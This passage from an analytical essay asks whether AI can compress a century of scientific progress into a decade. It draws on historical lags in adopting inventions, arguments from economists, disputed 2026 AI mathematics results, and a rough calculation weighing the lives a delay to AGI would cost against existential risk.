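| Technology | Invention lag (years) | Diffusion lag (years) | Saved by inventing ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
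| Smallpox vaccine | 28 | 170 | 25 years (13%) |
| Synthetic ammonia | 12 | 30 | 11 years (26%) |
| Transistor | 21 | 48 | 19 years (27%) |
| Short wheat, best-watered areas | 12 | 5 | 11 years (64%) |
| mRNA vaccines, richer countries | 27 | 1 | 24 years (87%) |

These savings are upper limits, because better thinking could have shortened only part of each invention lag. Wheat takes time to grow, and Lilienfeld's amplifier had to wait for purer crystals. But some ideas, such as Hoerni's planar process, were delayed only because nobody had the time to try them.

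Supporters of the compression claim can also say that it is about invention, so slow adoption does not refute it. That is true of MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, but most people care about cures and cheap energy rather than unused designs.

A better reply is that a long lag delays benefits without necessarily reducing them. If AI produced a century's worth of inventions in the 2030s and each took forty years to spread, people in the 2070s would still see a century's worth of change in a decade. That would require people to adopt many inventions at once. A factory owner who is already rebuilding can install ten improvements as easily as one, but a drug regulator with ten times as many applications and the same staff cannot review them all as quickly.

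The COVID-19 vaccines show that governments can speed up adoption when they want to. But they did this for one disease in an emergency, and they cannot give hundreds of inventions top priority at the same time.

Adoption also slows AI more in some uses than in others. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, contrasts Waymo's driverless cars, which date back some twenty years, with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo has to learn from real roads, while AlphaZero could test its moves entirely on a computer. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. This is a fair point about the word "normal", but it doesn't affect the estimate of decades. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are more likely to be wrong if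 AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### Research compared with ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's value to come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy rather than from research.

According to official American figures, output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Research by private companies contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research contributed an estimated 0.2 points more. Formal research therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

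They also point out that American employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI could do any job, using it only for research would neglect most paid work.

The one-fifth probably understates what invention contributes. When a farmer replaces horses with a tractor, economists can count much of the gain as capital deepening, because the farmer bought a machine. But if no one had invented the tractor, the same money would only have bought more horses. Credit is hard to divide here for the same reason as with nitrogen and short wheat. Erdil and Barnett accept that new technology is essential in the long run, and that fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. National income is also a poor measure of some of the benefits Amodei has in mind, since a cheap cure for a disease may add little to it and still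 matter enormously to the patients.

Their other argument starts from a list of 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, such as writing papers and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The other four involved handling samples, using equipment or directing studies. If all 14 tasks counted equally and AI did those six without limit, Jones's formula would give a speed-up of 1.75 with the strictest bottlenecks and about 3 at θ = −1.

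Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can completely replace a medical scientist, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. If they are right, a sudden century's worth of medical progress would not surprise most people, because they would already have seen AI change their own work.

Engineers might achieve broad automation with thousands of separate programs or with a few general ones, so it does not obviously favour narrow AI. But it does weaken the assumption, shared by Amodei and many of his critics, that the choice between narrow and general AI is mainly about who makes the discoveries.

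### Machines that do research themselves

The lessons from ammonia and railways apply to AI only if it behaves like earlier technologies. It may not, because AI could design other inventions, which no ammonia plant ever did. Hybrid breeding changed how people developed new corn varieties, and the IMF (2025) notes that earlier industrial revolutions also brought new methods of invention. But in those cases a person still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant. If an AI system could do those things too, the number of human inventors would no longer limit the number of inventions.

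Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is good at prediction within an existing theory but bad at replacing the theory. An AI system trained on electrical measurements might have predicted them perfectly without leading anyone to radio, which came from equations that implied waves nobody had detected. This objection fits AlphaFold well, but it less clearly fits general models that can write out a chain of reasoning and follow its consequences.

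The largest test so far comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. They cover geometry, algebra, logic and theoretical computer science. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. If even half of the results are correct and new, a machine has done research on a scale that no narrow system in the historical cases approached. That would also make it hard to defend a 2023 suggestion in The Gradient that AI systems may be better viewed as tools that imitate and pass on human culture.

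Nobody yet knows how many of the results are correct. OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. About 42% of the main results have such a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An OpenAI representative told the website Retraction Watch that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

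Caution is reasonable because OpenAI has been wrong before. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's list. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of the list had missed. The Lean proofs make the 2026 claims much easier to check, but people still have to judge whether a proof answers the question that mathematicians cared about.

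If 58% of the 372 groups lack a Lean proof and each of those takes an expert two weeks to check, checking them all would take more than eight years in total. Many mathematicians can share the work, but some of the papers are barely readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. This episode seems to strengthen Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that producing new findings is not what holds science back.

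OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about nine groups of results for every hundred problems, although a group may answer more than one problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem suit the method, and readers of a history of successful inventions face the same difficulty.

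It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI could have thought of some of them, because they are very specific or contradict what experts believed. These mathematicians suspect that the model posed the questions itself, and OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked. If they are right, the model did something that people did in every historical case. But people may not need the answers to questions that no mathematician had asked. Counting manuscripts could then exaggerate the progress, just as counting protein structures exaggerates AlphaFold's.

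Credit is also in dispute. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the solution is evidence of what a general model can do with a human lead. That is still impressive, but it is closer to what von Wendt and Aguirre recommend.

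It is similarly hard to tell how much people contributed to AI companies' software achievements. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found later in Google's account that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so outsiders could not check how much of the design came from people. Kapoor and his colleagues did accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

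This evidence weakens the claim that only people can be inventors. It is weaker support for Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade, because mathematics is close to the best case for AI. Mathematics needs no laboratory animals or clinical trials, and a computer can check many of the answers. By Jones's reasoning, general AI should speed up mathematics first and most. Similarly many results in biology, confirmed by experiments, would be much better evidence for the forecast.

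### How much speed is worth

A technology does not have to bring its benefits quickly to be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition requires a change to be practically irreversible and says nothing about how long it takes. Synthetic nitrogen fed relatively few people in its first decades, and nobody now thinks it unimportant on that account.

Small increases in speed also add up. Jones notes that American productivity has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, enough to transform how people live. Another 150 years at that rate would raise living standards about 15-fold, while 2.6% a year would raise them almost 50-fold. That speedup, to less than one and a half times the historical rate, is far smaller than the compression claim requires, and narrow tools might plausibly achieve it.

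People could also gain a good deal from spreading old inventions faster. The Gradient cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries use new technologies explain a large part of the differences in their incomes during the twentieth century. The smallpox vaccine, for example, already existed, and most of that century's smallpox victims needed a better supply of it.

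Delaying an invention can still cause substantial losses, as Gollin and colleagues' estimate for the Green Revolution suggests. Slow diffusion doesn't justify delay either, because an invention that comes ten years late usually makes every later stage ten years late, whether the technology takes five years to spread or fifty. The exception is an invention that would have had to wait anyway for something else it needed.

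Aguirre argues in Keep The Future Human that even the most promising medical advances would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society. We can roughly calculate how large that danger would have to be to justify delaying AGI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that treatments from AGI would prevent a third of those deaths, or 20 million a year. A ten-year delay would then mean 200 million more deaths, or 2.5% of the eight billion people now alive. Assuming that waiting removes the extra danger created by rushing, it saves more lives on average only if rushing adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. That threshold would be lower if we also counted future generations. It would be higher if we doubted that a delay would make AI safer.

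Narrow AI changes this calculation because it can save lives during the wait. If narrow tools could supply half of those treatments in the meantime, the delay would lead to 100 million deaths instead of 200 million, and an extra danger of 1.25 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay. Aguirre's case for waiting therefore becomes stronger with every disease that narrow systems help to cure, even if they never match the pace that Amodei expects from powerful AI.
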